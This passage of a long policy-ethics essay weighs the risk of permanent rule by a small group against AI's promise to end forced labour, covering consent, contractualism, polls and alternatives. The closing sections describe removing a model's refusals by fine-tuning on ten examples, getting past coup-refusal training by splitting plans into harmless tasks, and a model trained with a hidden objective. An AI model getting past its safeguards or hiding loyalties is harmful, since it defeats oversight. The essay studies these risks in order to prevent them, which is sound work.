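Bostrom's older argument may apply to rule by a few even though humanity would survive, because his definition of existential risk covers more than extinction. As *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) points out, it includes anything that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of life from Earth, such as AI that takes power from humans for good without killing them. Permanent rule by twenty people could also qualify, depending on what they did with the future. They might fill the galaxy with happy subjects or forbid anyone to leave the planet.

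The objection about prediction is the stronger of Barnett's two, but it is weakest against lock-in. Most policies fade because later people change them. Denkenberger, a commenter on Barnett's post, argued that keeping humans in control would have enormous long-term effects. Barnett replied that preventing an AI takeover might only postpone the loss of control, making the benefit brief by astronomical standards. Denkenberger answered that even if humans were 99% likely to lose control eventually, the remaining 1% chance would still be worth an astronomical amount. The same arguments could also apply to tyranny. Stopping one group from seizing permanent power is worth less if another will do it a century later. However, if lock-in is possible at all, its effects are among the few that would not fade.

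Another commenter, Charlie Guthmann, objected that one can't claim ignorance about the harms of AI and then treat its benefits as guaranteed. This seems right, and it applies more strongly to exploitation than to medicine. The claim that robots will free the kiln worker depends on forecasts of the price of robots, the law in her country and who will feed her afterwards. These are easier to predict than the year one million, but harder than most questions about housing.

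Still, Barnett is surely right that arguments from 10<sup>23</sup> people can justify almost anything. The same arithmetic would justify a government keeping millions of people in bondage for a century to remove a tiny risk. A more modest view is that the next few generations count fully and the distant future counts for something, but not enough to settle every question. With a horizon of a few hundred years, a year's delay has to cut the risk by a few tenths of a percentage point to be worthwhile, which good precautions might plausibly do.

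### Leaving people out of the sum

Haggstrom objects mainly that the surgery paper omits future people, whom many living people care about. He regards Bostrom's stated focus on existing people as "a kind of deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown the reckless conclusion as a mere result of the assumptions. He also objects that the paper is about how well people's lives go and mostly leaves out what they want. Haggstrom doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for a life of a thousand years.

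Bostrom could fairly reply that working out what a theory implies is different from endorsing it. But the point about preferences is a good one, and it matters just as much when the danger is subjection. Using a single number for *s* means assuming that people mind being ruled only because of its effect on their well-being. Someone may want her grandchildren to be citizens even if they would be content as subjects. Preferences can also favour going ahead, since a bonded worker may want above all that her children never work at the kiln.

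Other critics draw an unpleasant consequence from a footnote in which Bostrom writes that his probability of extinction could also stand for the share of people who die when superintelligence arrives. If so, his basic model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as no worse than certainly killing 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept killing the 97%. Yet to anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, the 97% chance of extinction is worse, because it would most likely leave nobody alive to have children.

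Bostrom replies that the basic model shows only what raises life expectancy, and that killing people by lottery may be worse than letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same. He also notes that some people object to unequal results as well as to unequal chances. These replies are reasonable, but in making them he concedes that expected value leaves out something important.

In the break-even formula, an 80% chance that everyone becomes a subject counts the same as making 80% of people subjects for certain so that the other 20% can live in free abundance. The second arrangement, in which most people live badly so that a few can live well, is roughly what opponents of exploitation wanted to end. Spreading the risk evenly is fairer, but if the certain version is hard to accept at 80%, the exploited worker's break-even figure should not by itself settle what society may do.

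### Probabilities nobody can measure

Estimates of the danger from AI vary enormously. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses a scenario, based on an example from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, in which humans have a 75% chance of losing control during an unregulated rush to build AI that outperforms top experts. Vasco Grilo, commenting on Barnett's post, put the chance of human extinction in the next ten years at one in ten million. The two numbers describe different events and periods, but those differences can't fully explain a gap of several million times.

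Poor estimates of the risk matter much less for the break-even calculation than for the calculation about delay. Someone who would accept any risk below 80% doesn't need to know whether it is 5% or 40%. With a thousand-year horizon, however, the exploited worker should wait a year if that cuts the risk from 20% to 19.94%, and no forecaster can tell those two numbers apart. In practice, people who take long views can ask only whether waiting would make rule by a small group more or less likely.

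According to Gan, nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe, but the effect could be large. In Gan's scenario, a company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows its original development plan. If it starts that plan a year late, it can do the same research with an eighth of its computers instead of half, because its computing power doubles every six months. It can then use much of the rest for more safety work. In one version, this reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have got from AI over five years. But the catastrophe in this scenario is humans losing control to the AI itself, so the same plan might not reduce the risk of rule by a small group.

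Gan also distinguishes between the risk from each month that a dangerous system exists and the risk from each advance to a more powerful one. Slowing down adds months but leaves the number of advances the same. How a pause affects the risk of tyranny therefore depends on the main danger. If it is that a president suddenly gets a robot army, a pause before that advance gives courts and parliaments time to prepare. If it is that governments are slowly building better surveillance with the AI they already have, a pause on new systems gives them more time to finish building it.

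### Keeping the option to stop

Uncertainty can itself be a reason to wait. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that, by a standard result in economics, a firm unsure about an irreversible investment should often delay it until it knows more. The value of being able to decide later is called option value.

Suppose the risk of rule by a few is equally likely to be 5% or 60%, and five years of study would reveal which. The table shows the average number of years of free abundance over a 40-year period.

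| Person, and life under the rulers | Go ahead now | Never go ahead | Wait five years, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited worker, *s* = 0 | 27 | 8 | 24.6 |
| Exploited worker, *s* = −1 | 14 | 8 | 20.3 |
| Comfortable person, *s* = 0 | 27 | 24 | 30.1 |
| Comfortable person, *s* = −1 | 14 | 24 | 29.3 |

Waiting is best in every case except that of the exploited worker who expects rulers no worse than death. She would go ahead even at a 60% risk, so the study could not change her decision and she would lose five years for nothing. But if she thinks the rulers might be worse than death, she has as much reason to wait as anyone.

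The example assumes that people learn by waiting, but they may not. Barnett points out that planes, lifts and anaesthesia became safe because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it. Gans formalises this argument in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, and finds that learning about harms from real use generally favours faster adoption. But according to Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, the argument is much weaker if nobody can undo the adoption of AI. Engineers can study a crashed plane and ground the others, but people who discover that they cannot remove their rulers can no longer act on what they have learned.

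The most useful models allow for both kinds of learning. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024), society learns about the dangers over time and does best to adopt the technology gradually. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster productivity growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a firm that learns both by expanding a technology and by waiting. It argues for a cap on how fast the firm may expand, which the regulator adjusts as new information arrives. Expanding slowly keeps open the option of stopping later. This approach suits the problem of exploitation fairly well, since a country could let robots take over crop picking and sewing but keep them out of the army until it knew more.

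Bostrom reaches a similar view by adding safety tests to his model. Once people can test a system, a rule to launch only if the tests go well, and otherwise to keep working, is better than a fixed launch date. He warns that tests are useful only if those in charge will let the results change their decision.

Waiting also causes irreversible losses, because people who die in bondage this year will not benefit from a safer launch later. Bostrom also lists ways a pause could go wrong. Repeated delays might turn a temporary pause into a permanent ban. A national security exemption could move AI into the military and make a coup more likely. A government that built a powerful apparatus to enforce the pause might become more totalitarian. Someone who supports a pause to prevent tyranny therefore has to say who would enforce it and who could remove the enforcers.

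Competition makes it harder to wait. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a catastrophe that would hit all rivals equally, whoever caused it, has no effect on when they choose to move, because each would suffer just as much if another went first. The prospect of rule by a small group, by contrast, gives the companies and governments that could wait a reason to hurry, because the winner of the race might be one of the rulers and the losers would be among the ruled. Most of the people who would gain from waiting have no say in whether these companies and governments wait.

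## Who may accept this risk on behalf of others

A surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, even if the surgeon is certain that the operation would extend the patient's life. Bostrom's calculation and the break-even probabilities are about whether a gamble is worth accepting. Whether anyone may impose that gamble on others is a separate question, and the sixth premise of the six-step argument is true only if someone is permitted to do so.

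Haggstrom opens *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) with a taxi driver who asks his passengers whether he should jump the gap in a rising bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane family would refuse, but the driver did ask, whereas Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has asked few or none of the eight billion people his products might endanger. Haggstrom grants that advanced AI could do far more good than saving five minutes, so it may be a much better bet than the jump. That gives people a reason to accept the risk, but it doesn't justify taking the risk without asking them.

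### Consent

Doctors need each patient's actual consent, but this standard is hard to apply to a whole society. Haggstrom takes the difficulty from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. If everyone has a veto, no large project can go ahead, because someone will always object. If people have no veto, they cannot opt out, and it is misleading to say they gave informed consent. Haggstrom therefore asks for a weaker standard of elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his later essay, he criticises Bostrom's surgery paper for not mentioning consent and asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. No institution could hold a worldwide vote today, and most people live in countries without free and fair elections.

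People may have tacitly agreed to this risk, but using a chatbot is a poor sign that they have. In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults, 49% used chatbots (The Next Web, *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*, 2026) and 63% said that AI was advancing too quickly (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). At least 12% of adults must therefore use chatbots and also think AI is advancing too quickly. David Hume made a similar objection to John Locke, who thought that anyone who so much as travels on a country's roads consents to its government. Hume replied in 1748 that one might as well say a man accepts a captain's authority by staying on a ship, though he was carried aboard asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea.

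Hypothetical consent is what a person would agree to if asked. It justifies operating on someone unconscious, because nobody can ask him. But pollsters and governments can ask most living people. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin also argued that hypothetical agreements do not bind anyone. If a man would have sold a painting for 100 dollars on Monday, and learns on Tuesday that it is a masterpiece, nobody can make him sell it for 100 dollars on Wednesday. Future generations are the best case for hypothetical consent because they cannot answer. They would also bear most of a permanent loss.

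Consent also has to cover the total risk from a series of steps. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept a 2% risk of extinction from AI development. Haggstrom points out that if companies apply this limit to each new model separately, extinction would be more likely than survival after 35 releases at 2% each. Similarly, a public that accepted a 2% risk of rule by a small group for robot soldiers, another 2% for automated courts, and so on could end up facing a high total risk that it never agreed to.

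### Prospects and outcomes

Contractualism is meant to respect each person without giving everyone a veto. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued that an act is wrong if nobody could justify it by principles that others could not reasonably reject. To test a principle, one compares the strongest objection any single person has to it with the strongest objection any single person has to the alternatives. Because objections are compared one person at a time, small benefits to many people cannot add up to outweigh a grave harm to one.

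Contractualists disagree about how to weigh individual complaints when nobody knows who will be harmed. Suppose a million children will catch a deadly virus. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another keeps 999 in every thousand healthy but fails in the rest, who die. Every child has better prospects beforehand, or *ex ante*, with the second vaccine. But judged by outcomes, or *ex post*, the thousand or so children who die have a worse complaint than any child with a limp. Frick (2015) defends the *ex ante* view in *Contractualism and social risk*. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* defines it as the view that people should act on principles that satisfy the strongest individual claim, where a claim's strength depends on the policy's expected value for that person.

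We can apply this to rule by a few using the same illustrative scale as before, on which a year of free abundance is worth 1, being dead 0, the exploited worker's present life 0.2 and the comfortable citizen's 0.6. If the chance of rule by a few is 23%, and the rulers' cruelty would make life worth −1, going ahead is worth 0.54 a year to both the worker and the citizen (0.77 − 0.23). The worker gains 0.34 and the citizen loses 0.06, so the worker's claim is much stronger and the *ex ante* view permits going ahead. It would permit this up to a risk of 30%, at which the worker's gain and the citizen's loss would both be 0.2.

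Judging by outcomes seems to reverse the answer. If the rulers take power, the citizen ends up 1.6 worse off than if everyone had refused, while the most the worker can miss out on through a refusal is 0.8. But anyone who compares outcomes and ignores their probability would have to refuse even if the chance of tyranny were one in a million. *The Luckless and the Doomed*, which defends the *ex post* view, accepts that this view seems to prohibit a range of useful activities that most people think are fine.

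The *ex post* view can be repaired by discounting each complaint by the chance that somebody will have it. With vaccines this hardly changes anything, because some children are almost sure to die. But under rule by a few, everyone outside the group would lose together, so the chance that a given citizen becomes a subject is nearly the same as the chance that anybody does. The repaired view permits going ahead if the risk is no more than about 33%, which is close to the *ex ante* limit, so the dispute between the two views matters less here than one might expect.

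Some people will almost certainly lose their jobs to robots and get nothing in return. On *ex ante* views, which judge people's claims by their prospects beforehand, Bangladesh's garment workers would have a strong claim if everyone knew that they would be these people. If nobody knew which country it would be, each worker's claim would be weaker, though just as many people would end up destitute. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, objects that *ex ante* views give moral weight to irrelevant information about who people are. Suikkanen would count both the harms that happen and the risks people have to live under.

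*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting complaints only for objective chance, not for ignorance. On that view the 23% figure may be the wrong one to use, because much of it reflects ignorance. For example, it may already be a fact, though nobody has discovered it, that each improvement in AI speeds up the next enough for one company to get far ahead of the others. If so, the people who would suffer from this have nearly full-strength complaints now. This seems right about what they could say afterwards, but people deciding today can hardly use facts they do not have.

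People often justify everyday risks by promising to compensate the victims. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the *ex ante* view cannot explain why victims should receive anything, because it bases their claims only on their prospects before the outcome is known. Governments could still set up a fund for displaced workers before robots replaced them, but no one could do this for people whose rulers cannot be removed, because those rulers would control the fund.

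### One decision for the worker and the citizen

One decision binds both the worker, who would take this gamble, and the citizen, who would not. The table shows the results of applying five rules to the same case, with a 23% chance of very cruel rulers.

| Rule | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Whatever the larger group wants | Each person votes by his or her own prospects |
| Veto for whoever could lose most | Refuse | The citizen could lose 1.6 and the worker 1.2 |
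| Priority for those worst off now | Go ahead | The worker's prospects rise from 0.2 to 0.54 |
| Veil of ignorance, best average | Go ahead if more than 15% of people are like the worker | The average life today is then worth less than 0.54 |
| Veil of ignorance, best worst case | Refuse | The worst life is worth −1 after going ahead and 0.2 after refusing |

**Majority vote.** A vote counts the worker's large gain and the citizen's small loss equally. An American referendum would also bind people in Bangladesh, who could not vote in it. More seriously, the majority might abolish majority rule for good. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person may not sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to get rid of it. A majority that abolished majority rule would also be giving up the freedom of its grandchildren and of everyone who voted no.

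A veto protects whatever exists now. Giving the citizen one seems reasonable because he has further to fall, but the worker would lose 0.8 if free abundance never came, and nobody offers her a veto over that. The American politician John C. Calhoun argued that each major interest in a country should be able to block the others. He mainly had slave owners in mind, who, like the citizen, had a lot to lose.

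**Priority for the worst off.** The exploited worker is the worst-off person today, and she wants to take the risk. The objection, as before, is that cruel rulers would create billions of people worse off than she is. Her willingness should also be treated with caution, because she accepts a dangerous gamble only as Locke's captain would pay almost anything for an anchor, out of desperation. If a company could help her safely but offers only the gamble, from which it expects to profit, it is arguably exploiting her again.

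**The veil of ignorance.** Behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, people choose a society without knowing who they will be in it. The economist John Harsanyi had earlier used a similar device, in which people have an equal chance of being anybody, and concluded that they would choose the highest average well-being. If a share *e* of people live like the worker and the rest like the citizen, the average life today is worth 0.6 − 0.4*e*. Going ahead is worth 0.54, which is better than today's average if *e* is above 15%. Forced labourers are about 0.3% of the world's population, and people living on less than 3 dollars a day are about 10%. Both shares are below 15%, so Harsanyi's chooser would refuse unless many more people have lives as bad as the worker's. But if life under the rulers would be only as bad as being dead, and not worse, going ahead is worth 0.77 and this chooser would accept whatever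 the value of *e*.

Rawls thought that people behind the veil would make the worst position as good as possible. Harsanyi found this absurd as a general rule, because someone with a dull, badly paid job in New York would have to turn down an excellent one in Chicago in case the plane crashed. Rawls replied that the rule suits only special choices, in which people cannot estimate the probabilities, care little about gaining more than a guaranteed minimum, and could hardly accept the worst outcome. Rule by a few fits the third condition well and the first fairly well. But Rawls's case for caution is weaker here than it looks, because the guaranteed minimum is life at the brick kiln, and anyone who might turn out to be the kiln worker would care a great deal about gaining more.

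### The risk of doing nothing

Refusing to build advanced AI also binds people who never agreed to it. Nobody has asked the kiln worker whether she accepts another twenty years of brickmaking. Decker notes in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people raise each other's risk of death every day, by driving to work or passing on the flu, and infers that imposing a risk cannot by itself settle the argument. This is right, since a ban on all risk without consent would forbid ordinary life. But drivers face the same sort of risk they impose, and voters can change the traffic laws. The kiln worker cannot impose any comparable risk on an AI company, and nobody could change the rules after lock-in.

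Most people also think it is worse to harm someone than to fail to help. By that standard, a company that decides not to build robots is less to blame than the kiln owner who enslaves workers. A government that bans advanced AI has a weaker excuse than the company, because it would be using force to stop other people from helping. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 35.6% of Americans agreed that, given the potential benefits, it would be irresponsible not to create AI. The charge of irresponsibility is only as strong as the evidence that the machines would free workers and that someone would then feed them.

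### The people deciding now

Haggstrom's taxi driver would die in the crash too, which gives him a reason to be careful. The head of an AI company has the same reason if the danger is extinction, but if it is rule by a few, he might be one of the rulers. Going ahead is worth 1 to someone who is certain of a place among the rulers and would enjoy ruling as much as free abundance, however likely tyranny is. Even a 50% chance of a place raises the value of going ahead from 0.54 to 0.77.

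Altman has apparently considered this outcome. According to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026), citing a report in *The Information*, he told staff about a scenario in which one developer's AI improves itself and the company uses its wealth to "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that rivals need. He called that terrible and favoured international oversight. He also reportedly said that OpenAI could not risk losing ground to competitors. Each statement is reasonable by itself, but the head of every leading company could make both and keep racing.

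Haggstrom describes how distrust produced the race. The founders of OpenAI distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI later distrusted OpenAI. Each group may have sincerely believed that the world would be safer if it got there first. Haggstrom suspects that glory and ambition drive Amodei more than money does, and warns that high intelligence does not protect people from motivated reasoning. He admits elsewhere that guessing at other people's psychology is fraught. The objection does not depend on such guesses, because even honest judges may not hear their own cases.

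The people with a conflict of interest may still be right, and they know more about AI than almost anyone. Their conflict is a reason to use their evidence but give the decision to somebody else. It is hard to find a decision-maker with no stake in the outcome. Presidents also stand to gain, and nonplus thinks that heads of government play a part in most of the risk. Comfortable citizens have a smaller interest in rejecting the risk, since exploited labour keeps the shirts they buy cheap.

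### What people tell pollsters

Americans want AI development to slow down. YouGov (2026), polling for *The Economist*, asked about its pace twice in a few weeks, and hardly anyone wanted it to go faster either time. Support for slowing down was a little lower in the polls that let people say they were unsure.

| Poll | Sample | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 5,119 US adults | 63% | 19% | 2% |
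| YouGov, 9–11 May 2026 | 1,549 US adult citizens | 71% | 27% | 2% |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June 2026 | US adults | 65% | 22% | 1% |

Results are similar when polls offer a policy. Balara (2025) reports a Fox News survey in which eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, found in 2025 that 64% wanted an immediate pause until advanced AI was proved safe. But when the AI Policy Institute (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters to compare approaches, most preferred safety measures to either an outright ban or no rules. This institute also campaigns, in its case for regulation, so its choice of options may be biased. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, which has no obvious stake in the issue, reports in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)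 that 68% of 1,320 adults thought the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% thought it had done too much.

Many Americans also fear concentrated power. Seven in ten think big technology companies and their chief executives have too much of it, according to Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026), though a trade group of smaller technology companies paid for that poll. Fox News' *Voters see Big Tech as greater threat to US* reports that by 2026 voters worried more about technology companies than about government, whereas in 2019, 58% had worried more about government and 35% more about the companies. In a survey of 2,064 adults, large majorities thought AI companies encourage AI use partly to gain more power, according to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026).

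Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closest to asking about legitimacy. It asked 1,397 American adults whether the people or organisations leading AI development represent their interests. 5% said yes, 46% did not know enough to say, and 47% said no, up from 37% a year earlier. Few people in any income group said yes.

Poorer Americans are more worried about AI than richer ones. Quinnipiac found that 60% of people with household incomes under $50,000 expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 41% of those with household incomes over $200,000. YouGov found that 56% of people with family incomes under $50,000 were somewhat or very worried about AI replacing jobs they rely on, compared with 47% of people with higher incomes. These findings count against the assumption that people with bad jobs are eager for machines to take them.

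Between countries the pattern is reversed. People in emerging economies trust and accept AI more than people in rich ones, even after allowing for age and education, according to Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*. India, Nigeria and Egypt are among the most favourable. Stuff (2026) reports that nearly 80% of young people in a survey covering ten low- and middle-income countries, including Nepal and Sierra Leone, expect AI to improve their education. But a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries in spring 2025 found more concern than excitement overall. All of these questions were about AI as people know it, such as chatbots, so a favourable answer is not agreement to risk permanent dictatorship.

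Some surveys report separate results for manual workers or people with less education. In Quinnipiac's, 59% of blue-collar workers expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, against 50% of white-collar workers, but the sample included only about 270 blue-collar workers, so the gap could be due to chance. The Foundation for American Innovation describes an August 2025 survey in which 55% of American workers without a college degree saw new technology as more of an opportunity than a threat. None of these results shows whether low-paid workers would accept a risk of rule by a small group to end bad work. Bonded workers would be the hardest to survey, because an owner who can stop them from leaving can probably also keep pollsters out.

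## Whether the gain can be had with less of the risk

The fifth premise of the six-step argument is that no safer route offers the same gain. If the police freed a bonded worker first, for example, she would not need to take the risk of advanced AI. People who reject the premise usually have one of three alternatives in mind: ordinary laws and public spending, machines that do the worst jobs but could not run a country, or advanced AI that no small group controls.

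### Ordinary policy

Governments have already greatly reduced child labour without advanced AI, though this decline is not a measure of exploitation. About 246 million children were in child labour in 2000. By 2024 the number had fallen to 138 million, of whom 54 million did hazardous work. According to UNICEF's *Despite progress, child labour still affects 138 million children globally* (2025), the number rose sharply between 2016 and 2020, then fell by more than 20 million, and the world missed its target of ending child labour by 2025.

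The ILO and UNICEF's *Child Labour* lists legal protection, benefits for poor families, free schooling and decent jobs for adults among the policies that help. Raising families' incomes may reduce child labour more than banning it does. Child labour in Vietnam fell by nearly 30% in the mid-1990s, and the economist Eric Edmonds found that higher incomes explained 80% of the fall among families that had escaped poverty. In India, Prashant Bharadwaj, Leah Lakdawala and Nicholas Li found that child labour rose after a 1986 ban. The ban pushed down children's wages, and poor families apparently sent their children to work more to make up for the lost income.

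Forced labour has proved harder to reduce. The ILO's *Acting against forced labour* (2024) estimates that 27 measures against forced labour imposed by private employers and criminals would have a one-off cost of 212 billion dollars. That is 0.14% of world output, or about 8,400 dollars for each of the 25.3 million people the plan covers. The measures include helplines, training for labour inspectors and judges, lawyers for victims, and shelter, cash and healthcare for people who get out. For comparison, big technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI infrastructure (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

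The ILO also estimates that ending private forced labour would raise world output by 611 billion dollars a year. The calculation is

gain in output = *N* × Δ*W* × 1 / (1 − *c*(1 − *t*))

where *N* is the number of people freed, Δ*W* is the rise in each person's yearly pay, *c* is the share of extra income that other workers spend, and *t* is the tax rate. The ILO assumes that freed workers spend all of their extra pay. The people who sell to them then spend part of what they receive, and so on, until each extra dollar of pay has added an average of 2.40 dollars to output. The result is probably too high, because the formula does not subtract what exploiters would stop spending once they lost their profits. But it also leaves out gains from better health and schooling, and 0.14% of world output would be a reasonable price for freeing people even if it returned nothing.

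Spending $212 billion would not end forced labour by itself, and the ILO warns against simply weighing the cost against the benefit. People also need enough income to turn down an abusive job, or to get through an illness without borrowing from a moneylender who will make them work off the debt. Four billion people have no social protection, meaning benefits such as sick pay and pensions. Providing a basic level of it would cost low- and middle-income countries an extra 3.3% of their output each year. Low-income countries alone would need an extra 52.3%, which they cannot pay.

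Progress is slow partly because money is short and partly because most forced labour is in informal businesses, which labour inspectors seldom visit. Forced labour is also very profitable, and exploiters can use some of the profits to bribe officials. CTV News reports that about three quarters of the profits come from sexual exploitation. Governments that impose forced labour themselves are a separate problem, which the ILO's plan does not cover.

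Waiting has a cost here too. If governments put the plan off until 2045 and forced labour merely kept pace with population, they would have 31.5 million people to free, at a cost of 246 billion dollars. Child labour is also falling too slowly. The ILO and UNICEF say that ending it within five years would require progress 11 times as fast, which implies about 55 years at the present pace. (The fall since 2020 has been faster than that and would finish the job in under 30.)

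Governments could have afforded all this long ago and did not do it, which someone who wants to go ahead with advanced AI can cite as a reason to do so. But the same governments would have to share out what the robots produced. If they will not spend 0.14% of world output once to get people out of brick kilns, it is hard to be confident that they would support those people for life, even in a much richer world.

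Ordinary policy also offers a smaller gain. The kiln worker would still need a job after the police freed her, quite possibly in a sweatshop. Suppose her life improved from 0.2 to 0.4 on the same scale. Her break-even probability would fall from 80% to 60% if life under the rulers were no better than being dead, and from 40% to 30% if it were worth −1. Both lower figures are still above nonplus's estimate of 23%, so she might still choose the gamble.

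### Machines for the worst jobs

Until about 2005, small boys, many of them trafficked from South Asia and Sudan, rode racing camels in the Gulf. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates then banned child jockeys, and camel owners switched to crude remote-controlled robots that weighed a few kilograms and could hold a whip. The robots were not cheaper than the boys, whom owners paid little or nothing, but they made the ban easy to obey.

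A machine that can replace exploited workers does less to end the exploitation when labour laws aren't enforced. India has had a strict law since 2013 against making people clean sewers by hand, and a company in Kerala has made a sewer-cleaning robot since 2018. Men from the lowest castes still die in the sewers because contractors find it cheaper to send them down.

Robots like these could not help anyone seize a country, but each does only one job. Picking fruit, sewing and cleaning need machines with more general skills, and Barnett argues that the usefulness of AI cannot be separated from its danger. For example, a robot that could clean any hotel room would have to navigate strange buildings, handle unfamiliar objects and cope with people in its way, all skills that an occupying army would also want.

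This is a good argument about general-purpose robots, but Forethought's coup scenarios depend on AI that beats the best human experts in areas like strategy, hacking and weapons design, and cleaning hotel rooms requires none of these skills. Cheap robots may not require such AI either. Forethought cites a rough estimate that mass production could cut the cost of humanoid robots from about 18 dollars an hour to below 1 dollar. They would still need much better skills to match people at every task, and superintelligence might supply those sooner. A country that stopped short of superintelligence would therefore probably free fewer workers, and later.

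Others would change what companies use AI for. In *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that AI should help workers instead of replacing them. They criticise "so-so" automation, which removes jobs without making anything much cheaper or better (Spencer, 2024, *AI, automation and the lightening of work*). Their example is the self-service checkout, which is no more productive than a cashier but saves the shop a wage because customers do the scanning. They prefer AI that gives workers new tasks or makes them better at old ones, such as systems that help radiologists.

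Acemoglu and Johnson would use subsidies, tax reform and stronger unions to push companies in this direction, because a company that only wants to cut costs will prefer to replace people. They reject a universal basic income as "defeatist". In their view it accepts a future with little work, and no payment can make up for the purpose and standing people get from a job.

Spencer replies that Acemoglu and Johnson are trying to preserve work when they could be lightening it. People want time away from their jobs as well as good jobs, yet shorter hours are not among the pair's many proposals. Spencer would use automation to cut working time and improve the work that remains.

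Spencer's case is stronger for the worst jobs. Hardly anyone gets purpose or standing from working off a debt to the owner of a brick kiln. Acemoglu and Johnson's proposal suits workers who can leave their jobs, but tools that made an indebted kiln worker more productive could even harm her, much as the cotton gin harmed slaves.

It does have a political advantage, because people whom employers still need keep their leverage. Shorter hours could preserve much of that leverage too. If machines took over half of all working hours, a country could employ half its people full time, or everybody for half the week. Both options use the same amount of labour, but the second leaves everybody able to strike. Neither arrangement would survive advanced AI without laws to protect it.

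### Sharing what the machines earn

Supporters of advanced AI could instead try to give everyone part ownership of it, through a public fund that would hold shares in AI companies and pay the dividends to citizens. Altman proposed a similar scheme in *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), in which large companies would hand over shares worth 2.5% of their value every year. If the public kept all of these shares, it would own 22% of each company after ten years and half after about 27, which is slow if AI replaces workers much sooner.

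Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, vetoed about half of the payment, and the state's supreme court ruled that he could. Two years later Alaskans elected a governor who had promised to restore it in full. People ruled by a small group could not punish those who cut their income, as Alaskan voters could.

The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues set out in 2020, is a contract in which a company agrees to share its profits if they become extremely large. For example, a company might promise 1% of its profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and half of everything above that. At present world output, a company with annual profits of $2 trillion would owe $155 billion, or $19 for each person on Earth. With profits of $20 trillion, it would owe about $720 per person.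 So the clause would raise large sums only if one company earned a large part of the world's income, and a company that powerful might be able to ignore the courts.

A company might also drop such a promise well before then. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its non-profit parent. In 2025 it removed the cap and gave the non-profit about a quarter of the company's shares. That may be a good deal for the non-profit, but the company changed the terms before the promise had cost investors anything.

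A tax on AI use would take a percentage of each payment for an AI system's work. Amodei suggested 3% in 2025. If AI companies took in 100 billion dollars a year from American customers, this would raise about 9 dollars per American. If they took in 6 trillion, roughly a fifth of the American economy, it would raise about 530 dollars. A parliament could raise the rate. A poor country could tax AI used within its borders, but not a robot that sews shirts in Germany. A government that got most of its income from this tax would also depend on AI companies as oil states depend on oil.

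Altman has also suggested giving everyone a share of computing power, which people could use, sell or donate. In 1992 the Russian government tried something similar with state-owned industry, giving nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares. Many people needed cash and sold their vouchers cheaply to speculators and company managers. A government could avoid this by letting people rent out their computing power for a year at a time but never sell it. But whoever ran the data centres could still switch the computers off.

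### Sharing control of the machines

Income schemes would not stop a coup. To prevent one, Forethought proposes changing the AI systems and how governments buy and supervise them.

Developers could train AI systems to refuse to help anyone seize power, just as soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, contains such a rule, which applies even to orders from Anthropic. But anyone who can retrain a system may be able to remove its refusals. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues got an OpenAI model to comply with harmful requests by training it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Forethought therefore wants security that even a company's senior executives can't bypass, so that no one person could order the retraining.

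A plotter could get around an AI system trained to refuse to help with a coup by splitting the plan into harmless-looking tasks. After a disputed election, each side may also accuse the other of staging a coup. The system would then have to judge which side was legitimate, and that would give whoever trained it a lot of political influence.

Auditors could look for hidden loyalties by examining a model, its training data and its training code. Anthropic researchers tested this kind of audit in 2025 by training a model to pursue a hidden objective and asking four teams to find out what it was. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could question the model but had no access to its training data or internal workings, failed. The result is encouraging, but a company with much better AI than its auditors have could hide a loyalty more carefully.

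Forethought also recommends that armies buy AI from several suppliers. The table shows the effect of this if each supplier independently has a 10% chance of building a hidden loyalty into its AI.

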